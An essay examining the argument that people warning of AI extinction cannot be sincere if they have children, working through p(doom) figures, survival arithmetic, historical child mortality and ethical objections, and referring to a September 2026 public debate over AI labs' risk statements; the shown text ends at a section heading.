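# "If they really believed it, they wouldn't have children": an argument against AI risk concerns and the replies to it

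## What the argument says and who makes it

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence think it could kill everyone. The blogger Sean Goedecke traces this worry among AI researchers to the mid-2000s. One of the many replies from critics concerns the people giving the warning rather than the technology. Many of those people have children. The critics argue that nobody who really thought humanity had only a decade or two left would start a family, so these people can't really believe it, and nobody else needs to worry.

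This is the children argument. In steps, it runs:

1. Anyone who sincerely expected AI to cause human extinction would not have children.
2. The people who warn of extinction have children.
3. So they do not sincerely expect it.
4. So others need not worry about it.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Anyone who disputes the argument must therefore reject step 1 or step 2, or accept that the speakers are insincere and dispute the move to step 4.

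Most of the dispute is over step 1, but step 2 also needs care. It is false as a claim about everyone who gives the warning. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who has warned about AI for years, has no children, partly because of what he fears would follow if people lost control of AI systems, according to Vesti.bg's *Майките срещу AI*, a Bulgarian version of a CNN report from September 2026. The argument also applies only to people who already held the belief when they chose to have a child. A mother who first heard of the danger last month, when her son was already ten, did not act against her belief by having him.

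### Three different conclusions

Critics who set out from the same observation end up in different places.

Some conclude that the speakers are lying. In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, the critic who writes as Internet of Bugs sorts "Doomers" (a mostly hostile label for people who think AI catastrophe likely) into true believers and "grifters", and admits that this isn't a charitable description. People can accuse the speakers of lying without mentioning anyone's family. To reach that accusation from the children argument, a critic needs steps 1 to 3 and also the premise that the speakers know they don't believe what they say. Step 3 establishes only that they don't believe it, and they may not be lying, because people are often wrong about their own beliefs.

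A milder conclusion is that the speakers hold the belief only weakly. They would affirm it in a survey and defend it in conversation, but it doesn't affect decisions such as choosing a school or taking out a mortgage. This conclusion also requires steps 1 to 3, with "sincerely expected" in step 1 meaning a belief strong enough to govern what a person does. It is the easiest of the three to defend because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest.

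The strongest conclusion, that the risk is small, requires all four steps, and step 4 does not follow from step 3. If everyone who warned of extinction were a fraud, their testimony would not count as evidence, but the technical arguments would be no stronger or weaker. To get from step 3 to step 4, a critic has to add that these people know the facts better than outsiders do and that their conduct reveals what they know.

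The extra premise has some merit, because most people can't check the technical case and have to rely on experts, and the choices experts make for their own families are informative. If the engineers who designed a bridge say it is about to fall but regularly drive their children across it, a bystander has some reason to trust the bridge. But their behaviour is reassuring only if they privately think the bridge is sound. If they believe their own calculations and have failed to take them to heart, their driving across is no evidence that the bridge is safe. So a critic who wants to conclude that the risk is small has to assume that the speakers are concealing a low estimate. The charge that they only half believe in the danger is milder and more plausible, but it gives much less reassurance.

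### Existential risk, p(doom) and timelines

An *existential risk* is a risk that humanity either dies out or survives but permanently loses its prospects. For example, Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* lists "enfeeblement" as one outcome, in which humans gradually hand control to machines until they can no longer decide, or even understand, where humanity is headed. Some people have also speculated that AI systems might keep humans as pets. Children could still grow up in these bleak futures, so a prospective parent would have to think about them differently from extinction.

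*p(doom)* is shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 99.99% for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, and around 20% for Elon Musk. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and well-known sceptic, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has said 10% to 20%, but he has also said that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

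These people may not all be guessing at the same thing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is on the same list at 10% to 25%, but his figure is for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of everyone dying.

*Timelines* are a person's estimates of how soon AI far more capable than humans will arrive. They are separate from p(doom). A researcher who expects such systems by 2030 may think they will probably be safe, and one who expects them in 2090 may think they will kill everyone.

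A couple deciding whether to have a baby would need both the probability of extinction and the period it covers. Two people might each give a p(doom) of 10%, one meaning within ten years and the other within a hundred. Assuming for simplicity that the risk is the same every year, the first person's annual risk is about 1% and the second's about 0.1%. If those rates hold, a child born today has about a 17% chance of dying in the extinction before turning eighteen by the first person's estimate, and about a 2% chance by the second's.

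The word "expected" in step 1 is also ambiguous. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told CNN in a report carried by Scripps News that he thinks extinction is "the most likely outcome". He expects it in the ordinary sense. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% expects humanity to survive but is frightened by the chance that it won't. For the children argument to apply to that person, step 1 would have to be that nobody who saw even a 10% chance of extinction would have children, which is a much stronger claim and harder to believe.

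### Where the argument appears

The children argument seems to have no standard statement. A signed article may well set it out in full, but no critic is known for it the way LeCun is known for dismissing doom. It appears mainly as a retort in comment threads and in paraphrases by people answering it, so it is hard to say how many critics hold it or which of the three conclusions most of them have in mind.

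Similar arguments are easier to find in print. In June 2024 an article in Salon (2024) asked why, if "AI doomers" were really so worried about the race to build human-level AI, they were taking part in it, and in some cases had funded or founded the companies running it. A forum commenter argued that anyone who truly believed in AI doom would be a nihilist and would see worrying as a waste of time. Goedecke describes readers who thought the warnings could not be sincere, because a real believer would be "bombing datacenters instead of posting on Twitter". Each of these is a conduct test, an argument that people's sincerity can be judged by whether they act on their beliefs. Other versions concern pensions, bets or street protest. The version about children is especially pointed because having a child is about as long and as personal a commitment as most people ever make.

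People who worry about AI risk are often the ones who take step 1 most seriously. They want to know whether it's true because they are deciding whether to have children, not because they want to catch anyone out. In the forum discussion *Is the AI timeline too short to have children*, the person asking wonders whether a happy childhood would be "fundamentally false" if the child's life were going to be short. A parent of a toddler replies that the joy of being small was all about things happening at the time, like reading books and playing games. The essay *Raising children on the eve of AI* puts the question bluntly ("Is it even ok to have kids?") and adds that people facing other awful prospects have asked it before, including the parents of the writer's friend, who took it to their priest in the 1980s.

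These people disagree on the answer. *Mourning a life without AI* says that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people in all areas, will derail everyone's life plans, and that humanity is pretty likely not to survive. *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* argues against changing one's plans much because of that risk, and compares the mood around AI to that of young people who bring up climate change when asked about having children.

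These posts come from a small, self-selected group, so they can't show how often AI worries change people's minds about having children. They are evidence against the crudest form of the insincerity charge, though, because someone who was only pretending to believe in extinction would have no reason to agonise over what it meant for a baby. They also give step 1 some support, since at least a few believers feel the reluctance to have children that the critic says a believer ought to feel.

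### How the question reached the public in September 2026

Few people outside the field had reason to wonder whether AI researchers meant what they said until 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

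Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied within minutes that Coxon was right (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. He put the chance of that at more than 10% within the next decade, an estimate that, unlike most p(doom) figures, specifies an outcome and a time frame. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

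Coxon expected disbelief, and The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* quotes him insisting that "This is not a marketing stunt". He said executives and senior researchers played down their fear to the press, choosing sensible-sounding words, and admitted it in private. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Neither man can prove what his colleagues say in private. But both contradict the idea that insiders are privately calm, which a critic needs in order to infer from the speakers' conduct that the risk is small.

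Many people still reacted with disbelief, and took Hubinger's post for a disastrous public relations slip or calculated fear marketing. Anthropic was at the time weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Axios compared the statement to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. It sounded strange because people don't expect someone who believes such a thing to say it and then go back to work.

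When the public questioned the sincerity of people who believed AI was dangerous, it mostly asked why they kept jobs building it. NDTV carried an article with three explanations: some think the benefits are worth the risk, some think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and some think a less careful rival will get there first if they stop. Coxon had addressed the question in his own thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduced at length in Turkish. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the danger, and that people at Anthropic understood it well but were in a race and believed nobody else would act responsibly.

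That answer deserves more attention than it got. Coxon came close to making the critics' milder charge about one company, that people there hold the belief without taking it in. He said people at the other had taken it in and carried on regardless. He had some standing to judge, having joined Anthropic from OpenAI earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, he found its safety efforts sincere but left anyway.

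Later reports made it harder to treat the two posts as a stunt by one company. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported on 10 September that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and turn out safe. He was taking a safety role at OpenAI, a competitor with no obvious interest in promoting Anthropic's share sale.

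The more serious sceptics mostly disputed the claim itself. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP's *Doomsday tech* that the percentages were "absolutely unscientific". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, described the practical obstacles to making a lethal virus and called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reported that Coxon himself conceded that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey. Whether or not these objections are right, they don't depend on whether Hubinger means what he says, so someone can hold that the risk is small on grounds like these without using steps 1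 to 3.

Some parents began to fear AI only after they had children, and having children made the fear worse. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), the CNN report that also featured Krueger, describes two of them. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher who knew a good deal about AI and jobs, read the warnings on her way home from dropping her children at school and stopped in the street. She said that she reacted as a mother. The writer Liz Black had thought hard about climate change before having her son three and a half years earlier, but the possibility that AI could end humanity hadn't crossed her mind. Lately it had become a constant background worry. According to the same report, polls by the start of September had found that 64% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become powerful enough to seriously threaten humanity's survival, a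 group that must include many parents.

### The usual reply

The short reply to the children argument is that many prominent researchers who worry about extinction are parents. Less prominent people in the field also describe themselves as worried parents. In the forum post *Is anyone else also getting more worried about hard takeoff* (a hard takeoff is a sudden leap to superintelligence), a writer who works on AI risk describes two adored toddlers. The writer ranks runaway AI and nuclear war as the two greatest threats to the children's lives, and thinks it nearly certain that a "super-dangerous" leap in AI will come while they are alive.

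People who give this reply are offering a counterexample to step 1: parents who, they say, do hold the belief. The critic has already counted the same parents under step 2, as proof that they don't really hold it, so pointing to more parents won't settle who is right.

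## How a risk estimate bears on the decision to have children

Does believing in the danger give someone good reason to stay childless? This can be assessed without counting parents. If it does, parents who profess the belief need to explain why they had children. If it doesn't, step 1 loses most of its appeal, because there is no reason to expect believers to stay childless. The question is one of prudence, meaning what makes sense for the parents given what they want. Whether a short life would be unfair to the child is a separate question.

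### From a risk estimate to a child's chances

Suppose a couple think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years, and the same chance in each later decade if humanity survives until then. (Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers only the next decade, so the later figures are an assumption.) Suppose also that their child will live to exactly 80 unless AI kills the child first.

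A constant 10% risk of catastrophe per decade is equivalent to about 1.05% per year, where each year's risk is the chance of catastrophe if none has happened already. A child has a 0.9 chance of getting through one decade and a 0.9 × 0.9 chance of getting through two. Eighteen years is 1.8 decades, so the chance of reaching eighteen without a catastrophe is 0.9^1.8, or about 83%.

Expected years of life take a little more work. The idea is to add up the child's chance of being alive at each moment between birth and 80. If p is the risk per decade, the sum comes to:

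expected years = (1 − (1 − p)^8) ÷ λ, where λ = −ln(1 − p) ÷ 10

The 8 is the number of decades in 80 years, and λ is the rate of risk per year, which nearly equals the annual risk when the risk is small. At 10% per decade, λ is 0.01054 and 0.9^8 is 0.430. The child's expected life is therefore 0.570 ÷ 0.01054, or about 54 years.

If the risk is 50% per decade, the annual risk is 6.7%, and a child's chance of reaching eighteen falls to about 29% (0.5^1.8). A child who would otherwise live to 80 has an expected life of about 14 years. This is (1 − 0.5^8) ÷ λ, or 0.996 ÷ 0.0693, where λ is the constant hazard rate per year.

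If the danger ends after ten years, a child who is alive at ten is sure to reach eighteen, so the chance of reaching eighteen is 90% at a 10% risk and 50% at a 50% risk. At a 10% risk, the child lives an average of 9.49 years of the first decade and has a 0.9 chance of another 70 years, for an expected lifespan of about 72 years. At a 50% risk, the first decade adds 7.21 years on average and the rest adds 0.5 × 70 = 35, for a total of about 42.

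| Risk of extinction | Chance of reaching 18 | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% per decade, indefinitely | 83% | 54 |
| 10% in the first decade, none afterwards | 90% | 72 |
| 50% per decade, indefinitely | 29% | 14 |
| 50% in the first decade, none afterwards | 50% | 42 |

Two people could both say "50% within ten years" and each mean a different one of the last two rows, in which case one expects three times as much life for the child as the other. Someone who puts the risk at 50%, confined to a single decade, expects only about twelve years less for the child than someone who puts it at 10% in every decade, indefinitely. A prospective parent can therefore learn very little from a p(doom) until the person giving it says what happens if humanity survives.

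The 42 years is also only an average. Under that assumption, half of the children die before they turn ten and the other half live to 80.

Which pattern is more realistic depends on why someone is worried. If the danger lies in one transition, when AI first becomes far more capable than people and either stays under control or doesn't, then most of the risk falls within a few years and the survivors are fairly safe. If every new generation of AI carries a separate risk, the danger continues for as long as people keep building them. The dangerous decade also needn't start at birth. If the decade with a 50% risk is the child's second instead of the first, the chance of reaching eighteen rises to 57% and expected life to about 47 years.

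Believers in the single transition may also expect something very good after it. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a 2026 forum post whose writer thinks such AI will probably arrive within a decade, predicts that it will bring medicine that extends healthy life far beyond what people now expect. If survivors lived to 160, a child facing even odds of death in the first decade would have an expected life of about 82 years, slightly more than the baseline. A lifespan of 160 is too speculative to plan a family around, but a person who sincerely holds both beliefs can consistently think that a baby has good prospects on average.

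### Lowering the estimate

Some people who worry about AI risk make the decision easier by lowering their estimate of it. The forum essayist who compared the mood around AI to young people's talk of climate change starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 10% existential risk from AI this century, which Ord says could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The essayist then divides by five to get 2%, arguing that sweeping forecasts about technology usually fail. The essayist points out that Americans have about a 1.5% chance of dying from an opioid overdose, and that hardly any couple would think it reasonable to agonise over that when deciding whether to have a baby.

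The division by five is a personal rule of thumb, as the essayist more or less admits. It also isn't needed, because even without it, Ord's 10%, spread evenly over a hundred years, gives a child a 98% chance of reaching eighteen and an expected life of about 77 years. Even his upper figure of 30% gives a 94% chance and an expected life of about 70 years.

A commenter complained, fairly, that the title seemed to promise an argument for keeping one's plans even if the risk was high, whereas the essay mostly argued that the risk was lower than people think. The essay is useful to someone who has absorbed a gloomy mood without thinking about the odds, but not to a parent who really puts extinction at 50% within ten years, whose sincerity critics most doubt.

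### What the parents want, and when they get it

A couple who have never much wanted children can stay childless because of a small risk, or no risk at all, while even a large risk may not deter a couple who have wanted a child for ten years. The survival model can't account for this difference because it only counts years, not how much they are worth to anyone.

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks it very likely that AI would wipe out everything of value if people built human-level systems reasonably soon. He still answers yes when asked whether it makes sense to have kids. He says they make the world and their parents' lives better, even if the world then ends, and that missing out on them would be deeply sad. For someone who values children as he does, the belief doesn't make staying childless the better choice, though others may disagree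 about how much children are worth.

Timing complicates this, because parents lose sleep and spend money from the start, while some of what they look forward to, such as knowing the child as an adult or having grandchildren, is decades away. A forum contributor who worked on AI risk and was expecting a child that year called this a valid concern. Someone who assigns a high probability to disaster within two years has a fairly strong case for not spending those years pregnant or looking after an infant.

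Only an extreme forecast supports that argument, though. If the risk were 50% per decade, 81% of babies would still reach their third birthday. That figure would fall to 35% if the risk were 50% every two years. Even under an estimate that sounds catastrophic, most families would get through the exhausting early stage but would be likely to lose the later years.

Prospective parents may also be wrong about when the rewards begin. One parent in a forum discussion had assumed that a child wouldn't be worth having if the world ended within a few years of the birth. A month after their first baby arrived, they suddenly and deeply felt that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. This is one person's report from the first weeks with a newborn, and parents who feel the opposite are less likely to post about it. Still, it is a reason not to put too much trust in a childless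 person's guess about when the burdens and rewards will come.

Parents who fear an AI catastrophe have to live with that fear while raising their children, a drawback that people sometimes forget. Another forum contributor overlooked it in calling having children a "freeroll", a bet with nothing to lose, on the grounds that having kids is great if AI goes well and makes no difference if everybody dies. A new parent commenting on *Raising children on the eve of AI* was surprised by the weight of strongly wanting to give a daughter a good world and feeling unable to. A person who knows that they would think about extinction at every birthday party has a real reason to hesitate, and the stronger the belief, the stronger the reason.

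### Waiting it out

People who fear the next ten years might wait and have the child afterwards. Whether waiting helps depends almost entirely on how the risk is spread over time.

If the annual risk never changes, waiting doesn't help. A child born in 2036 would face the same odds from birth as a child born today, and there is also a 10% or 50% chance that nobody would be left to have it. If the danger ends after ten years, any child the couple have after waiting gets the full 80 years, but they can have one only if humanity survives. In the 50% case, the average comes to 0.5 × 80 = 40 years of life, compared with 42 for a child born now. Waiting therefore gains no years on average. It removes the possibility of having a child who dies young, but the couple will have no child at all if humanity doesn't survive. Some couples would accept that and others wouldn't, and neither choice is evidence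 of how seriously they take the risk.

All of this assumes that the couple can still have a child ten years later. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* advises people not to rush, and predicts that fertility medicine in the 2030s will make childbearing in one's forties roughly as routine as it now is in one's thirties. It also says that women who feel hurried often settle for the wrong partner, a reason that doesn't depend on the forecast. But a couple who rely on the forecast can't undo their decision if it turns out to be wrong. The danger, which a commenter in another discussion described as "nothing happens", is that AI progress stalls. The medicine is then least likely to arrive on time, and the couple are most likely to be alive and well at 48 and wishing they had had a child.

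A 27-year-old can wait five years to see how AI develops and lose little, but for a 39-year-old the same wait may amount to deciding never to have a child. Some people conclude that couples who want children should have them sooner, because the rewards of parenthood would start earlier and the children would be less dependent by the time AI starts to disrupt daily life.

### Doubt about one's own forecast

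The calculations so far assume the couple is certain of the rate of risk, but few people are. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise says she may be entirely wrong about what is coming, or wrong about when. She doesn't want to be a crackpot who leaves her children unprepared for a fairly normal future, and she notes that history is full of groups who wrongly believed the world was about to end.

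This sort of doubt lowers the estimate, and it also raises a child's life expectancy for any given ten-year estimate. Suppose a woman gives even odds to two views of AI, one on which the risk is 50% per decade indefinitely and one on which there is no risk. Her p(doom) for the next ten years is 25%. If she were certain of a constant 25% per decade, her child would have a 60% chance of reaching eighteen and an expected life of about 31 years. Given her actual beliefs, the figures are 64% and about 47 years. The extra sixteen years come from the possibility that the alarming view is false. Each decade without catastrophe would make that view less credible to her, and after the first she should put its chances at one in three.

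So two people can sincerely give the same p(doom) for the next ten years while one has much better reason to expect that a child of theirs would reach adulthood. Mowshowitz uses this kind of uncertainty to argue for living a normal life even when p(doom) is very high. He says that a normal future could still happen, and that people who haven't prepared for one will be miserable as it approaches.

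Another argument from uncertainty is weaker. A forum writer who works on detecting dangerous pathogens admits to planning for retirement and raising children as if the future would resemble the recent past. The writer argues that if AI makes everyone rich or kills everyone, personal choices won't have mattered much, so it makes sense to choose as if AI will turn out to be no bigger than the internet. That is reasonable for a pension, which is worth little in either extreme. It applies less well to having a child, because the child would exist in all of those futures, and a couple can't just ignore the ones in which the child dies at six.

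### Time taken from the work

A small number of people who think AI might kill everyone can do something about it, and they might also decide against having children because they think their time is better spent reducing the risk than raising a child.

Anna Salamon, who was already trying to get people to work on AI safety in about 2008, had met people who were putting parts of their lives on hold because they saw AI as an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), she proposes that how much of normal life to suspend should depend on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it. Skipping sleep may help someone who has five hours to solve a problem, but it is a bad idea for someone who has a year. Working punishing hours at a mind-numbing job can make sense if it will definitely pay the mortgage and save the house, but if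 nobody knows what would work, people are usually better off staying healthy, curious and generally capable.

She thought AI was a poor reason for sacrifice on both counts. It wouldn't have surprised her much if the most dangerous period was only a couple of years away, or more than thirty. It mattered more to her that nobody had a good idea of how to proceed. For all she knew, many of the people exhausting themselves on a particular approach might contribute just as much by building up their general abilities. She was therefore "actively not excited" about people setting aside their romantic and reproductive goals because of AI risk, though she said this was probably the hardest of her opinions to justify.

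Part of her reason was personal, as she explained in the comments. In about 2016 she really wanted to try for a child, but she decided that she probably shouldn't because timelines looked short and she thought she could contribute to the safety work. She consulted everyone nearby who might understand the psychology, and even a few years later the people she asked mostly thought the decision had worked out. She later concluded that it hadn't. She had ended up in "a sort of bleached out depression" and found it hard to care about anything, which she attributed partly to having given up on the child.

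Salamon's case is awkward for the children argument. She did what step 1 says a believer would do, for the reasons a critic might expect, and came to think it was a mistake, though she still thought AI might kill everyone. If she was right, sincere believers have a reason to have children that comes from their concern about AI, because people who can no longer care about anything can do little to help in an emergency. But hers is a single case, and she can't know how she would have felt if she had chosen differently.

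A commenter posting as Buck disagreed with Salamon about sacrifice in general and thought a fairly high rate of burnout might be acceptable. Buck argued that some people are good enough to hire only if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week, and that it might be worth their trying even if many of them gave up, especially if early work counts for more than later work. Salamon replied that she would agree if the whole problem were one engineering project lasting a year or two, but she didn't think it was. She recalled telling herself in 2009 that she only needed to work hard for five years, maybe ten, because after that her share of the effort would be negligible. Thirteen years later she still thought her contribution mattered. People who postpone having a child until the crucial period is over can easily underestimate its length in the same way.

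Rob Bensinger, another commenter, objected to treating AI and family life as separate concerns. He argued that parents who save for their children's college fees have just as much reason to reduce the chance that AI kills their children before then. He is right, and so wanting a family can motivate the work as well as take time from it. But that motivation doesn't give parents more time. Wise says she doesn't really believe theories that parenthood makes people more productive, especially for mothers. Mowshowitz is more optimistic, since people can do only so much creative work in a day, but he too makes an exception for a handful of people so well placed to help that he isn't sure what they should do.

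The advice could change under Salamon's principles. The couple of years that she allowed for in 2022 have passed without catastrophe, and Hubinger's admission in September 2026 that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence suggests that researchers still have a poor understanding of how to proceed. If they found a clear plan and had three years to carry it out, the people needed for it would have a strong reason to postpone having children during that time.

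None of this applies to a worried nurse or bus driver, whose free time doesn't affect AI. Even for researchers, declining to make the sacrifice is poor evidence of insincerity. Many oncologists have children, and people don't usually take this as a sign that they doubt the dangers of cancer.

### When half of all children died

People who defend having children despite the risks from AI often mention the past, when parents routinely faced a high risk of losing a child. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019), which relies mainly on estimates gathered by Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson, reports that about a quarter of newborns in past societies died in their first year and about half died before adulthood. In Sweden between 1750 and 1780, 40% of children died before age fifteen. The share was about 45% in France and about half in Bavaria. Volk and Atkinson think that such figures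 are more likely to be too low than too high, because many infant deaths went unrecorded.

A 10% risk per decade looks less extraordinary beside these numbers. It gives a child about a 15% chance of dying before fifteen, which is the rate in Niger today, the highest of any country. In 1950 the global rate was one in four. A 50% risk that ends after ten years gives a child roughly the same chance of dying in childhood as one born in eighteenth-century Bavaria.

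A 50% risk of death every decade, continuing indefinitely, would be worse than the historical death rates used for comparison. About 65% of children would die before fifteen, compared with an estimated 56% who died before puberty at Indian Knoll, a settlement in what is now Kentucky, around 2500 BCE. Life expectancy would be about 14 years, whereas skeletons from an Iron Age burial site on Mallorca suggest a life expectancy of 23.

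At most of the risk levels in the table, people have had children in conditions as bad as the ones a worried couple imagines. But most of them weren't deciding in the way a couple decides now. Reliable contraception didn't exist, and most married people had children without deciding to. Married women in this period had between seven and eight children on average in Sweden, and about eight in France. Births on that scale are weak evidence of what these parents would have chosen. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because the children argument is about choice.

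They also had good reason to expect that some of their children would live. If each of six children has an even chance of surviving, and the deaths are independent, the chance of losing all six is one in 64. With a 50% risk of extinction, the chance of losing them all is one in two, however many children the couple have. In practice the deaths weren't independent, because siblings shared a house and its infections. Our World in Data's *How often did parents see their children die?* describes the English diarist John Evelyn and his wife Mary, who lost seven of their eight children, and Elizabeth Duncombe and William Brownlow, who lost thirteen of nineteen. But most couples who kept having children could expect to raise at least one.

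Children in the past did not all die at once. When a child died in 1700, the village, the cousins and the people who would one day inherit the farm were still there. Extinction would end all of that too, which removes much of the point of having children for people who have them partly so that something of theirs continues. But the past was crueller in one respect, because bereaved parents had to go on living, while parents killed in the same catastrophe as their child would not be left to grieve. Evelyn wrote that the joy of his life had ended when his five-year-old son Richard died in 1658.

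Our World in Data considers whether parents in the past were used to losing children and finds no sign of this in their diaries. Brownlow wrote that God had broken him asunder. The Evelyns went on to have more children after Richard's death. This history shows that people can expect to lose children, dread it, and still love and raise them, but it doesn't show that a couple with contraception and a 50% p(doom) would be wise to have them.

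### Where the argument has force

Step 1 is too sweeping as it stands, but some believers really would have a strong reason not to have a child.

A risk estimate bears most clearly on the decision when someone is nearly certain that extinction will come very soon. Suppose a man puts extinction at 90% within five years. If the danger ends after those five years, a baby born today has a 10% chance of reaching eighteen and an expected life of about nine and a half years. If the risk continues at the same rate, expected life is about two years and almost no child grows up. Unless he or his partner values the first couple of years of parenthood in themselves, it is hard to see why he would have a child. Mowshowitz accepts something close to this. He thinks it is fair to check whether people who say the world is definitely ending very soon are acting on that belief, but he objects when critics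 apply the same check to people who say only that it might end, at some time they can't predict.

A less dire forecast can be reason enough not to have children when the desire for them is weaker. A couple who are mildly in favour of children, and mainly look forward to having grown-up ones, could reasonably be put off by a 50% risk over the next decade, and perhaps by a much lower one. A young couple who expect one short dangerous period may sensibly wait, so being childless at 28 and parents at 36 is consistent with their beliefs. A researcher with a rare chance to reduce the risk in the next few years might also wait, even with a fairly low p(doom), because the reason is the work rather than the child's prospects.

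By contrast, a 39-year-old who has wanted a child for years and puts the risk at 10% per decade has almost no prudential reason to stay childless, even if AI frightens her badly. If she waits, she may lose the chance to have a child, and by her own estimate the child will probably grow up. Someone who knows only her p(doom) and that she has a child can't say she has acted against her belief. That also depends on how long she thinks the danger will last, how sure she is of her forecast and how much she wanted the child.

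## Whether it would be unfair to the child

A couple might badly want a baby, have good reason to expect it to make them happy, and still think it wrong to have one. In this version of step 1, believers stay childless because decent people don't create someone who may well die at six, and anyone who does have a baby is either wronging the child or doesn't believe in the danger.

### The complaint on the child's behalf

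The complaint often starts with consent, because parents choose the risk and the child has to live with it without being asked. But nobody can ask a child who doesn't exist yet. If the lack of consent made a birth wrong, every birth would be wrong, however safe the times. A commenter on *Raising children on the eve of AI* accepted that birth can't be consensual, but pointed out that much of parenting isn't either. The commenter thought parents can only apologise if their child ends up wishing they had chosen differently.

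In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) suggested that when we can't ask for someone's consent, we should ask instead whether they would later regret what we are doing. He imagined people who know from an early age that radiation from an old energy policy will kill them at about forty, and that they would never have been born under a safer policy. He thought they would regret having to die young, but not having been born.

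Julia Wise asked her older children nearly this question, and they said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. This is the right kind of evidence, but there is very little of it. The children were also answering their own parents, and Wise says they don't really grasp anything worse than the pandemic.

Critics also object that these parents foresee the harm. In a forum debate about whether to have a family despite AI, a commenter who opposes all procreation imagined a child learning that their parents had never expected them to drive a car or have a first kiss. The commenter was sure the child would feel like the victim of a cruel joke. Parents who foresee a harm bear more responsibility than parents who had no idea. But the child dies at the same age either way, and parents who expect a short life can try to make it a good one. Wise says she leans towards "more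 grasshopper, less ant", with more hugs and more travel, even when it means missing school. The parents' expectation makes the death worse for the child mainly if the child grows up dreading it, and Wise doesn't say much to hers about AI.

### A child certain to die at ten

The same commenter had a better argument. Any child might die of cancer at ten, but nobody chooses to conceive a child they *know* will, however badly they want one. If people hold back because having that child would be wrong, someone who is sure of extinction in ten years should not have children either.

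Another participant replied that a child with cancer dies sooner than the other children born that day, whereas a child who dies in an extinction gets as much time as they do. This answers only a small part of the objection. An extinction would spare a child the pain of being the only ill one in a class of healthy children. But most of what a ten-year-old loses by dying is the next seventy years, and that loss is no smaller because everyone else loses them too. If a hereditary disease killed every child on an island at ten, a couple there couldn't dismiss their doubts about having a child by saying that it would live as long as the neighbours' children.

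People wouldn't conceive the child with cancer for several reasons. Cancer hurts, and the parents would grieve for the rest of their lives, which they wouldn't do if they died in the same catastrophe as the child. Many couples in that position could also have a healthy child instead. Without these reasons, it is much less clear that the parents would owe it to the child not to conceive. One person in the debate said they would still have wanted to be born even if their parents had known that the child would die at ten.

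Hardly any parents who worry about AI are certain of extinction. Even if the risk were 50%, confined to a single decade, a baby would have an even chance of growing old. A steady risk of 10% per decade would be about as dangerous for a child as being born in Niger today, and few people would tell parents there that it is unfair to have children.

### A short life or no life

In the 1980s, the parents of one of Wise's friends asked their priest whether they could have a child despite the risk of nuclear war, and the priest said yes. Wise calls this fortunate for her friend. A commenter called that sleight of hand, which is partly fair, because if the priest had said no, the friend would never have existed and so could not have been unfortunate. The war also never came, so we can't tell from the story whether the priest would have been right if it had.

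Wise takes the worry to be that it is unfair to create people whose lives will end before they reach their potential, and she finds this very unintuitive. Her main reason is that a reasonably happy life that ends early seems to her clearly better for the person than never being born. She isn't sure about babies, but she thinks most children are having a pretty good time by age one or so. Even if her own children get only another five or ten years, she thinks those years are well worth having.

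She admits that the evidence about children's happiness is thin. She relies partly on a U-shaped curve, in which people are happier early and late in life than in the middle. Commenters disputed the curve, and one said that happiness seems to just decline with age, which would still put children among the happiest.

If Wise is right, it makes little difference to fairness whether a child's chance of dying young is 10% or 50%, because even a short life would be good for the child who has it. Her argument weakens only if the child is unlikely to survive infancy, and even at a constant 50% risk of death per decade, about 93% of babies would reach their first birthday.

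None of this makes an early death less sad. A parent can think it would be terrible for a daughter to die at eight and also think she is better off having lived.

### The non-identity problem

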